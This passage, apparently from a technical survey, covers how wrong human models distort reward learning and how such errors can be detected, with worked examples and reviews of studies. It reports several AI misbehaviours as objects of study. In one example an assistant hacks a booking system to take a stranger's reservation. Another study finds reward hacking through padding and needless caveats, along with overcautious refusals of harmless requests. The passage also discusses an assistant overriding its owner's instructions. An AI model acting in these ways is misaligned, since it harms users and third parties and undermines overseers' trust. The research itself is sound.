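The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle step holds because a person who adapts to a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't. A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore never does worse than one that treats someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. The robot can use this result to choose an assumption even when the data don't show which one is right.

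### Harmless and harmful errors

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a precise definition of when a wrong human model is good enough. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the way people really turn rewards into behaviour. The model f is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
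2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also at most ε apart.
3. People never behave in a way that f treats as impossible.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition matters most. R₂ is what the person really wants, and R₁ is a reward function that explains her behaviour perfectly under the wrong model. The definition therefore concerns errors that cannot be detected by comparing predicted and actual behaviour in that environment.

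Their 2023 paper used a stricter version of this definition, in which the two reward functions must have either exactly the same best policies or exactly the same ranking of all policies.

| Model the learner assumes | How people really behave | Is the inferred reward still sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Boltzmann with a different β | Yes, it ranks all policies correctly |
| Boltzmann | They take the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | Yes, it has the right best policies |
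| Perfectly optimal | In any other way | No guarantee |
| Any of the standard models | The same way, but with a different discount rate | No guarantee |

The second row is encouraging because it covers many kinds of careless or erratic people. It doesn't cover someone whose most common action is a mistake, such as a procrastinator who puts off a task on most days. The guarantees also apply only with unlimited data, so a wrong β can still mislead a Bayesian learner given only a few orders.

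Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that even a small error in the discount rate can cause a large error in the reward, a question the 2023 result on discount rates had left open. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means that both rank policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the distance between the learned reward and the true one isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true of an error in the model of how actions lead to outcomes.

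In the depot example, suppose the owner discounts at 0.9 but the assistant assumes 0.89. The owner makes the same bookings under functions A and B, so the assistant draws the same conclusion in either case. But when it plans with its assumed rate of 0.89, the depot route is worth 4.45 under A and −180 + 0.89 × 205 = 2.45 under B. The direct route is worth 3, so the assistant should use the depot if the owner has function A and avoid it if the owner has function B. For any smaller error in the rate, some pair of numbers more extreme than −180 and 205 would have the same effect.

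Errors about outcomes work similarly. Skalse and Abate imagine a robot on a slippery grid, where a step to the right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for a straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Nobody could tell the two apart on the slippery grid, but on a dry one, where the robot always goes straight, a step to the right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

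These are worst cases, since a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Few owners want what function B rewards, and if the learner correctly rules out such functions, the guarantee can hold again. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward function is in some set with 95% probability, and the learner searches only that set, then a guarantee for the set holds with 95% probability. The learner then relies on its prior to exclude function B, because the owner's behaviour can't rule it out.

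### Experiments with wrong human models

Hong and colleagues were more optimistic about small errors, partly because they set reward ambiguity aside. They also measured error as the distance between the numbers that define the two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be misleading. Doubling a reward function produces one that is far from the original, even though the same behavior is still best, while a reward function with very small values is close to its exact opposite.

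Hong and colleagues first used three simulated grids, where a traveller could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal of unknown value. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated travellers underestimated this chance, and others were short-sighted. As either bias grew, the error in the inferred value of the goal rose less than proportionally with the error in the human model.

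Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game where the learner had to infer a landing pad's position. The pattern was the same with simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. To test real behaviour, they trained a program to imitate ten people. These people tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of human models ranging from a near-optimal player to the imitation program. The closer the model was to the imitated behaviour, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

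This is good evidence that better human models help when the only unknown is a single number, such as the position of a pad or the value of a goal. Potential shaping and reversed wishes could not cause confusion because there was so little to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a wrong model causes a larger error. A person who sees at most four steps ahead goes for a nearby reward because a much better one is out of view. A Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards are nearly equal in value.

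*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies a robot's mistakes about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. If a person chooses an option the robot assumed was unavailable, the mistake is obvious, so the experiments left out such cases.

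The simulated robot learned from demonstrations in four 20 × 20 grids. It started with a uniform prior that included the true reward function, so its only error was in the set of options it assumed the person had. For each kind of error, Freedman and colleagues ran 24 tests and measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options.

| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
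|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and some others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real ones and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and some others | 0.228 |
| No | Some real ones and some others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. But regret reached 24.7 in one test in the last row. The worst inferences happen when a person has only bad options and picks the least bad, while the robot assumes she turned down better ones. In one case, the person chose between two long routes through lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava were available and inferred that she liked both lava and long journeys.

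Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake. A person considers only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests the end of the task, so she demonstrates a long route through lava. The robot assumes that she also considered stopping elsewhere, so it infers the wrong reward function, with a regret of 0.666.

Stated specifications carry the same risk, because the learner has to assume what else the person could have said. Suppose the delivery app only has buttons for "cost" and "speed", but the assistant believes there is also one for "careful handling". It considers low cost, speed and careful handling equally likely, and uses a β of 3 with the usual payoffs of 1 and 0. An owner who wants careful handling presses "cost" because she has to press something. The assistant's belief that she wants careful handling then falls from one third to about 0.05, because it thinks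 she passed over the button for it. With the right list of buttons, that belief would have stayed at one third. Pressing "cost" is ordinary behavior under the assistant's model, so no check on that message would detect the error.

### When the prior is to blame

A prior spreads probability among the hypotheses but does not change what any of them predicts. If the data are improbable under every hypothesis, changing the prior cannot fix the model. The fault must be in the human model or the hypothesis space, unless the data are a fluke. The same is true if no single reward function fits a person's behaviour in both of two environments.

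The operators can use this to test whether a wrong prior could be the whole explanation. The assistant's original human model predicts that owners say "cost" between 80% and 90% of the time, whatever the prior. If only 60% of owners' first messages say "cost", the prior can't be the only error. Later messages can show this even when first messages don't. In the case where nine in ten owners want low cost and owners mostly say what they want, 82% of first messages say "cost", which a prior of 0.2 would explain exactly. But 9% of owners say "speed" in both of their first two messages, and the assistant's human model would predict only 4% even if every owner wanted speed. So the human model is wrong, or the hypothesis space lacks a third kind of owner.

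Even when a different prior could explain the data, the error may lie elsewhere. Suppose 87% of owners say "cost" in their first message, when the assistant predicted 83%. Raising the prior for low cost from 0.3 to 0.7 would explain this. So would keeping the prior and raising the chance that speed-seeking owners say "cost" from 0.8 to about 0.86. With the first change, the assistant would predict that 1.9% of owners say "speed" twice, and with the second, 1.7%. Telling these apart reliably would take records from about 25,000 owners.

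To blame the prior with any confidence, the operators need separate evidence about the human model. They could give volunteers known goals and pay them for reaching those goals, as in the grid experiment that Milli and Dragan analysed. Some volunteers would earn more for cheap deliveries and others for fast ones, and the operators would count how often each group says "cost". If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second say it, the assistant's human model is probably sound, and the fault is likely in the prior or a missing hypothesis. But volunteers paid for speed for one afternoon may not talk like shop owners who have asked for low cost every morning for years.

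## What should a learner do when a check fails?

When a check fails, operators often have to respond before they know whether the prior, the human model or the hypothesis space is at fault. They can make the learner follow the stated specification, add what its model left out, make the learner less certain, or replace its model with a rival. Each response works for some faults but makes others worse.

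### Obeying or asking what is missing

The quickest response is to follow the specification as written. Milli and colleagues' robot does this permanently once it fails the obedience check. The learner doesn't need to diagnose why the check failed, but this response assumes that people's words are a better guide than the learner's inference in the situation at hand. A written reward function is a good guide mainly where its designer tested it, so literal obedience is safer and more reliable in familiar settings than in new ones.

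If the hypothesis space lacks something people care about, the lasting fix is to add it. The econometrician Timothy Armstrong (2025) reviewed statistical work on misspecified models and found that much of it takes this approach. Researchers expand the model until they can defend it as correct, then apply standard methods to it.

For a reward learner, expanding the model usually means adding a feature, and people have to supply it. The delivery assistant could ask the owner who keeps choosing the padded crate what its model is missing. She could then mark the past deliveries in which goods arrived damaged, and the assistant could learn to predict damage from the packaging and route. Predicted damage would become a new feature of each delivery option, an example of feature learning from human input.

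Once the feature exists, a few bookings can sharply raise the probability of the new hypothesis. Suppose the assistant gives "she wants unbroken goods" a probability of 0.1 and uses a β of 3 with the usual payoffs of 1 and 0. Each crate she books is about 20 times as likely under the new hypothesis as under low cost or speed, so three crates raise its probability to 0.999. But the same three crates would support any hypothesis written to explain them, including "she books whatever comes first on the form". Bayes' rule doesn't determine what prior a late addition should have. The operators should therefore test the new hypothesis on bookings she makes after they add it.

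Asking people which feature is missing fails if they can't say. It also fails if the fault was in the learner's model of human behavior, because the learner may then use the new feature to explain a habit as a preference.

### Making the learner less certain

The operators may know only that two sources of evidence conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A learner will be confident whether it relies on her words or her choices, but at least one of those conclusions is wrong.

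The usual Bayesian method multiplies the two likelihoods, which can give a strange result if either human model is wrong. Suppose the delivery assistant considers three objectives equally likely and learns from both the owner's messages and her bookings:

| Objective | Likelihood of her messages | Likelihood of her bookings | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
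| Speed | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
| Low emissions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.58 |

The low-emissions objective explains both sources badly but still ends up the most probable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the learner instead fall back to a broader distribution, and they specify what it should contain.

If the sources disagree about several features, either source may be right about each one, so every combination of their weights should remain possible, as should compromises between them. Suppose Alice's assistant can book flights that cost $1 and take nine hours, $2 and five hours, $6 and two hours, or $9 and one hour. She asks for the shortest flight but has usually preferred cheap ones. Her request favours the $9 flight and her history favours the $1 flight, but each of the other two would be best under some intermediate trade-off between money and time. The assistant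 should treat all four as possible choices and ask her.

The distribution must also be informative enough to act on. If both sources imply that a household robot should wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask whether to use it. Finally, where the sources support different behaviours, the distribution should give each roughly equal weight.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose multitask inverse reward design (MIRD), which treats the two inputs as reward functions written for different tasks. It looks for reward functions that fit behaviour between what the two inputs would produce, whereas simpler methods pick values between the numbers in the inputs. From theory and tests in a simple environment, they conclude that MIRD is a good choice when the learner has to act on the result. The variant MIRD-IF is more robust and more likely to include the true reward function.

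A learner with a broad posterior also needs a way to act without closing off options. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measure how much an action a would damage the learner's ability to pursue the objectives it still considers possible:

Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q(s, do nothing) − Q(s, a), 0)]

The average is over possible reward functions, and Q is the value of an action under each one. The learner subtracts a multiple of this impact when it chooses its next action, but not when it evaluates whole plans. It can therefore start a plan and pause before a step it can't undo. The delivery assistant could pack the goods and collect quotes, then check with the owner before paying a nonrefundable fare.

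Widening the posterior in this way assumes that the sources don't share a mistake. If the owner's messages and bookings both leave out breakages, their agreement makes the assistant more confident in the omission. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the more a method relies on the points where its sources agree, the less it protects against errors they share.

Some statistical methods make a learner less certain without a second source. One is the predictively oriented posterior, which comes from work on avoiding overconfident predictions and which Liu and colleagues use to detect wrong models. For the owner who says "cost" on half of mornings, it puts about 0.43 on low cost and 0.57 on speed, because that mixture predicts her messages well. But if she has one fixed wish, the 0.43 is not the probability that she wants low cost. An assistant that maximised expected reward would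 also send the courier every morning, as it would with the ordinary posterior.

Other methods, called generalised Bayes, can increase the penalty for moving away from the prior. If the penalty is ten times as large, ten messages count as one. After ten "cost" messages, the assistant that thinks speed-seeking owners say "cost" 95% of the time would then lower its belief in low cost from 0.3 to 0.29 instead of 0.20. But the assistant with the original figures would raise its belief to 0.325 instead of 0.58, so it would keep sending the courier. The larger penalty therefore helps only if the prior is better than the human model. Liu and colleagues note that the size of the penalty is hard to choose.

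### Switching to a rival model

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that uses one model at a time and compares it with a rival. A model here is a set of possible parameter values, with a prediction from each value about the results of every action. For a reward learner, it would combine a hypothesis space with a human model. The agent tracks the Bayes factor:

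Bayes factor = P(data | rival) / P(data | current model)

Each probability is an average over the model's parameter values, weighted by its prior. The agent switches to the rival when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α > 1, and switches back if it falls below 1/α. Ba cites a recommendation from the statistics literature to treat a Bayes factor of 20 as strong evidence. Between switches, the agent updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best under its current model.

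Ba proves that an agent can fail to detect a wrong model even with unlimited data and the true model available as a rival, because its actions determine which data it sees.

In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. His average sales are (effort + talent) × demand, and the effort costs him effort × (effort + 0.5). His talent is really 1 and demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. Suppose he is certain that his talent is 2. His sales disappoint him, so he concludes that demand is low and works less. He ends up making no effort and believing that demand is 1. His model then predicts average sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, which matches his actual average of (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. The correct model predicts his sales no better, so he has no reason to switch to it.

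If he is certain that his talent is 0, the error corrects itself. An effort of 1 makes him believe that demand is 4, which justifies an effort of 2. That effort makes him believe that demand is 3, which justifies an effort of 1. His effort alternates between 1 and 2, and no single level of demand explains his sales at both efforts. The correct model therefore fits better and better until he adopts it, however high his threshold is.

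Economists call the overconfident artist's position a self-confirming equilibrium. His action is best given his beliefs, and his beliefs correctly predict the results of that action, though they may be completely wrong about actions he doesn't take. A model survives against a rival if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually keeps it forever. Ba proves that, for at least one prior, a model can survive against any single rival exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent has some chance of settling into.

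Whether it survives under a particular prior depends on how concentrated the prior is. Under conditions that exclude some special traps, the prior must assign a total probability of at least 1/α to the parameter values that support such equilibria, which is only 5% when the threshold α is 20.

An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), applies the theory to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market, so they never see the returns that would prove them wrong. Extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

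### An owner who never gets to object

Ba doesn't discuss reward learners, but the delivery assistant can illustrate this, with invented figures. The owner wants low cost, but under every hypothesis in the assistant's model, she wants speed. Each morning, the assistant can send the courier at once or show her the price first and wait for her answer. The bill goes to her accountant, so she sees the price only if the assistant shows it.

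| Model | What she wants | Probability of saying "cost" | Probability of objecting to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, version A | Speed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Current, version B | Speed | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rival, which is true | Low cost | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose an owner who wants speed assigns a value of 1 to an immediate courier, 0.8 to a courier after a wait, and 0 to a van. Under either version of its model, the assistant calculates that showing her the price is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it sends the courier at once. It never sees an objection, and its only evidence is her routine messages.

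Version A predicts those messages exactly as well as the rival does. If the assistant initially gives version A a probability of 0.5, its model as a whole always gives the messages at least half the probability that the rival gives them, so the Bayes factor can never exceed 2. With a threshold of α = 20, the assistant never switches to the rival and keeps sending unwanted couriers. If it had given version A a probability of 0.02, the Bayes factor would eventually approach 50, and the assistant would switch. It can switch only if version A's initial probability is below 1/α, which is 0.05 here.

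Ba's agent normally sees its own payoff, but the assistant never sees how satisfied the owner is. According to Ba's *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025), the main results also hold in an application where part of the payoff is hidden.

The evidence against the assistant's model is easy to get. Each objection would multiply the Bayes factor by 9, so two objections would raise it from 2 to 162. If the programmers made the assistant show the owner the price on one randomly chosen morning in 20, it would probably switch within a couple of months. The assistant estimates that each of these mornings would leave her 0.28 worse off, an average of 0.014 a day. But it would never choose to show her the price, because she wants speed under both versions of its model, so the rule has to apply whatever the assistant believes, like the shutdown command that Carey recommends.

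### Surprise without a rival

Ba's rule is relative, so an agent may keep a model that explains the data terribly if the rival is just as bad. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an agent that reconsiders its prior when new information is too improbable under it, whether or not a rival does better. The agent has a weighted list of possible priors and starts with the one that has the highest weight. While new information has a probability above some threshold under that prior, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. If the probability is at or below the threshold, the agent returns to its list, updates all the weights on the new information and chooses the prior that now has the highest weight. Ortoleva's 2010 working paper gives the example of an investor who considered a financial crisis possible but very unlikely. When one happens, she may decide she was using the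 wrong economic model from the start.

Suppose the delivery assistant uses a threshold of 0.01, and the owner books the padded crate twice. If the owner wanted only low cost or speed, with a β of 3, the probability of two crates would be about 0.002, which is below the threshold. An assistant following Ba's rule, with a rival model that also included only cost and speed, would compute a Bayes factor of 1 and keep its model. An assistant following Ortoleva's rule would return to its list. If "unbroken goods" were on the list with a weight of only 0.01, it would now be about four times as probable as the original model. Returning to the list would not help if "unbroken goods" were missing from it.

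Ortoleva's rule needs care when data accumulate, because every long record is improbable. Under a model that correctly assigns "cost" a 90% probability each morning, 29 "cost" messages in a row have a probability of 0.047. With a threshold of 0.05, this ordinary record would make the assistant return to its list. That does no harm if the original model still has the highest weight, but a test based on a different summary of the messages, such as a count, would be more meaningful. Neither Ortoleva's rule nor Ba's helps the owner who never gets to object, since her messages are just what version A predicts.

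Replacing a model after a surprise breaks Bayes' rule. In theory, this exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that an agent that is almost always Bayesian is open only to small Dutch books. The risk is therefore a reason to make switches rare, but not to rule them out.

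### Caution that grows with poor fit

A learner can also keep its model and trust it less. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that values each action by imagining that every one of its models is somewhat wrong, in the direction that hurts most:

Value of a = average over models q of min over p of { E_p[u] + (1/λ) × R(p‖q) }

Here u is the payoff, p is an alternative prediction about the results of action a, and R(p‖q) measures how far p is from the model's prediction q. When λ is close to 0, alternatives far from q carry a large penalty, so the agent behaves almost like an ordinary Bayesian. When λ is large, the agent plans for much worse cases. Lanzani's agent sets λ to its models' average misfit per observation, divided by a constant c, so it becomes more cautious as its models fit past observations less well.

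In Lanzani's example, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1 and staying out yields 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but in the agent's two models the chance of heads is 90% and 40%. An ordinary Bayesian settles on the 40% model because it fits better, then bets on tails, expecting to win 0.2 per round but losing 0.2 on average. For Lanzani's agent, the misfit of the 40% model is about 0.081. With c = 0.1, λ is about 0.81 and betting on tails is worth about −0.19, so the agent stays out, as it would for any c below 0.2.

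An agent's long-run behavior depends on how fast its caution responds to misfit. Lanzani proves that an agent too lenient about misfit can settle only on actions an ordinary Bayesian could also settle on. One that is too demanding ends up planning for the worst case that its models don't strictly rule out. Under some conditions, including that one model fits best whatever the agent does, the rule based on average misfit avoids both problems. With a suitable c, the agent then earns nearly as much in the long run as it could have guaranteed itself, and does nearly as well as possible if its models are close to the truth.

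An agent that becomes less cautious when its models fit the data well, and more cautious when they fit badly, may never settle on one action. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models fit the results of a conservative policy well. The bank becomes less cautious and tries a more aggressive policy, but its models fit those results badly, so it returns to the conservative policy. A reward learner with this rule might alternate between following its instructions and overriding them.

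Two things limit the rule's use for reward learning. First, staying out of a bet pays 0 whatever the coin does, but the delivery assistant has no option that is safe for every possible owner, because safety depends on what the owner wants. Second, the agent's caution depends on misfit in the data it sees. Lanzani proves that if the agent settles on an action whose results one of its models predicts correctly, it is in a self-confirming equilibrium. If the assistant never showed the owner a price, its model would fit well and it would lose whatever caution it had.

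### False alarms and missed errors

A lower threshold catches more wrong models but also discards more correct ones. If the agent's current model is exactly right and has no unknown parameters, the expected value of the Bayes factor stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds α is then at most 1/α. With one rival and a threshold of 20, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever abandoning the correct model.

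Each extra rival adds to this risk. With ten rivals the limit is 50%, and the operators would need a threshold of 200 to bring it back to 5%. Ba's appendix gives an extreme example in which all outcomes are equally likely and there are as many rivals as outcomes. The agent starts with the true model, and each rival assigns nearly all its probability to a different outcome. Whatever happens first, one rival seems to have predicted it, so the agent switches to that rival. This works whenever there are more than α + 1 rivals, which means at least 22 for a threshold of 20. The new model recommends another action, but all the models make the same predictions about that action, so the agent never switches back. Operators who let a learner invent many explanations for a surprising order face the same risk.

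How the learner compares models also matters. A likelihood-ratio test compares each model at its best-fitting parameter values and ignores the prior, so it favours flexible rivals. Ba shows that if rivals can be complicated enough, no threshold lets any model withstand every rival under this test. The Bayes factor avoids this problem because it averages each model's likelihood over its prior, and so penalises a model that spreads its probability over many possibilities.

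That penalty can also count against a sound hypothesis space with a poor prior. Ba gives the example of a reader of slanted news who doesn't fully recognise the slant. The truth lies in the middle, and her model of politics allows for that, but she starts out almost certain that it lies on one side. She will almost certainly end up with a simpler model that allows only for the two extremes. If she had kept the original model, more data would have corrected her prior.

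How many false alarms the operators should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the delivery assistant's original figures, overriding the owner on the first morning is right for 70% of owners and obeying is right for 41%. If those figures are correct, a false alarm that makes the assistant obey lowers its chance of acting rightly by 29 percentage points. If nine in ten owners actually want low cost, overriding is right for 10% and obeying for 83%, so a missed error lowers that chance by 73 points. If these are the only two possibilities, the assistant should obey after an alarm if the chance that its prior is wrong is above 29 / (29 + 73), or about 28%.

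Suppose one such assistant in ten has the wrong prior, and the check catches 80% of those. If it also flags 5% of the assistants with sound priors, 64% of alarms are correct, and obeying is the better response to an alarm. If it flags 30% of them, only 23% of alarms are correct, and the operators would do better to ignore the alarms. A check that flagged every assistant would catch every wrong prior, but it would bring back all the faults of literal obedience.

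Higher stakes justify a much more sensitive check. In Carey's game, the safe plan is worth 1 and the risky one is worth either 2 or −50, so wrongly choosing the risky plan loses 51, compared with 1 for wrongly choosing the safe plan. A machine should therefore follow an order to take the safe plan if there is even a 2% chance that the risky one is worth −50.

The operators can also reduce the harm from false alarms by making the response temporary. Milli and colleagues' robot never regains its autonomy after failing the check, but Ba's agent can return to its old model if later evidence favors it. After an alarm, the delivery assistant could follow instructions for a month while showing the owner the price and speed of both options each morning. If she kept saying "cost" and then choosing the courier, the operators would have good reason to let the assistant override her again.

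## Evidence from language models trained on written rules

The delivery assistant is a hypothetical example, and most of the experiments so far used simulated grids or robot arms. Large language models provide evidence from systems that many people use. Developers train them on judgements of sample answers, made by people or other models, and on documents that set out how the models should behave. OpenAI publishes such a document, the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution. Researchers can therefore compare what the developers wrote with the objective a trained model appears to pursue.

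### From comparisons to a reward model

An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r. The usual likelihood is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. Developers fit the model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

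Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that these data record choices without the reasons for them. Suppose 60% of annotators are beginners who always prefer a plain explanation to a technical one, and 40% are specialists who always prefer the technical one. With β = 1, the fitted model scores the plain explanation 0.41 higher and correctly predicts that 60% of annotators will choose it. It would give the same scores if all the annotators mildly preferred plain explanations but often chose the technical one by mistake. The human model is wrong because it treats a difference between people as noise, but its predictions fit perfectly.

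Adding a third answer makes the error detectable, but only weakly. Suppose both groups rank it between the other two, so that each of the three pairs splits 60 to 40. No set of scores can reproduce these splits, because the plain answer's lead over the technical one must equal its lead over the third answer plus the third answer's lead over the technical one. The best fit predicts splits of 57%, 57% and 63%, and it would take about 600 comparisons of each pair to detect the difference reliably. Asking the same annotators twice takes far fewer comparisons. These annotators would always repeat their first choice, whereas people who chose at random, picking the plain answer 60% of the time, would repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

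Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell called unrecorded influences on people's judgments "hidden context". In 2023 they proposed distributional preference learning, which fits a range of scores to each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people may be judging the answer by different criteria. Later work has also used distributions over whole reward functions, which represent uncertainty about a single objective rather than differences among people.

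Hidden context at least makes annotators disagree. In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind describes errors that all annotators would make. A user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system to replace someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees that she has a table and gives a thumbs up, although she would have objected if she had known how the assistant got it. The learner's human model assumes that people judge what happened, but they can only judge what they see. Asking her again would not reveal the error, because she would still approve.

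Dragan also gives an example of an error in the hypothesis space. A little persuasion may help a user during training, so a reward model that adds up weighted features gives persuasion a positive weight. Such a model can't represent the possibility that a little persuasion is good and a lot is bad. She recommends keeping a full distribution over reward functions, so that the learner doesn't treat conclusions drawn from small doses as settled. She adds that this does not correct systematic bias in the feedback, which still leads the learner to the wrong conclusion.

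A large language model may already contain information about what people would object to, so one approach is to ask it directly. Dragan finds this promising but unreliable so far. In her example, a model rejects giving people an illusion of happiness when asked for an explanation, but accepts it when asked for only a yes or no.

### Recovering a trained model's objective

Inverse reinforcement learning can be turned on the trained model itself. The auditor becomes the learner, and the language model takes the place of the person whose objective is unknown. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the behaviour that ideal training with a penalty would produce:

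π_trained(answer | prompt) ∝ π_start(answer | prompt) × exp(β × R(prompt, answer))

Here each π is a model's probability of giving an answer, and β is higher when the penalty is weaker. An answer that became much more common during training must therefore have a high reward R. To estimate R, the researchers trained a network to distinguish the trained model's answer from four answers by the starting model. The score the network uses to choose is the recovered reward.

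Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models trained with five reward models whose scores they could look up. The rank correlation between recovered and actual scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction puts it at 0.89 or more in every case. The recovered and actual rewards favored the same answer in 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers also trained new language models on the recovered rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 46% to 49% of cases, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

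This is good evidence that a model's behaviour reveals much of the reward model behind it, but not that the reward model captured what people wanted. To check whether it had, Beigi and colleagues looked for reward hacking. They split the recovered reward into contributions from many features, then searched for features that added unusually large amounts to the scores of answers already known to be bad. In a model that padded its answers, they found 22 such features, including restatement and unnecessary caveats.

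The combined contribution of these features separated bad answers from good ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a random bad answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Simpler methods reached 0.58 to 0.79. When the researchers penalised the suspicious features in an overcautious model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused harmful ones about as often. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so it is better suited to explaining a departure someone has already noticed than to discovering a new one.

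### An audit that keeps its uncertainty

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, inferred a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They trained small and medium-sized language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then compared short continuations from the trained and original models, treating the trained model's continuation as preferred in a Bradley-Terry likelihood. Each candidate reward function was a weighted sum of text features, and each weight had a normal prior centred on zero.

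For the largest model (8 billion parameters), the inferred reward picked the trained model's text in 77% of pairs and separated toxic from non-toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.92. On a second task, helpfulness, it got 73% of pairs right.

The researchers divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. A language model trained on the reward inferred after the first round avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards inferred from the second round onwards, the text was fluent and about as free of toxicity as text from a model trained on the true reward. This shows that optimising an inferred reward can be harmful when it is based on very little evidence.

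Bou and colleagues propose a warning sign as well. A posterior that narrows from round to round shows that ambiguity is falling, and one that widens may indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward. In their model, however, the second half of this test cannot work. At the best fit, the variance v of each weight satisfies

1/v_after = 1/v_before + β² × Σ d² × E[p(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the comparisons in a round, d is the difference between the two texts on that feature, and p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice. No term in the sum can be negative, so apart from numerical error the variance never grows, whatever the comparisons contain. Contradictory comparisons can shrink the variance fastest, because they keep p near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. If beginners had chosen plain answers and specialists had chosen technical ones in equal numbers, the posterior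 would concentrate tightly around a weight of zero, wrongly implying that nobody cares about the difference.

The audit is more useful for spotting unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether uncertainty about the reward rose. This uncertainty identified the affected outputs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's own scores. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, uncertainty grows roughly with distance from the training data. High uncertainty is therefore a sign that the inferred reward has little support for that text, but the reward can still be wrong when uncertainty is low.

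### Disagreement about what a rule requires

Both audits compare a trained model with a numerical reward. To compare a model with a written document, auditors first have to work out what the document requires, which is hard.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and protecting the business. They measured how widely twelve models' answers differed in the value they favoured. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) then judged whether the answers from five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, complied with the Model Spec. The table gives the share of requests on which a majority of judges rejected, or could not clearly approve, all five models' answers.

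| Requests, 1,000 of each kind | All five models failed |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 5.1% |

The test uses five very different answers because a consistent document should allow at least one of them. If all five fail, the document may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found cases where it was, including some in which refusing a request violated the instruction to assume good intentions and helping violated restrictions on dangerous information.

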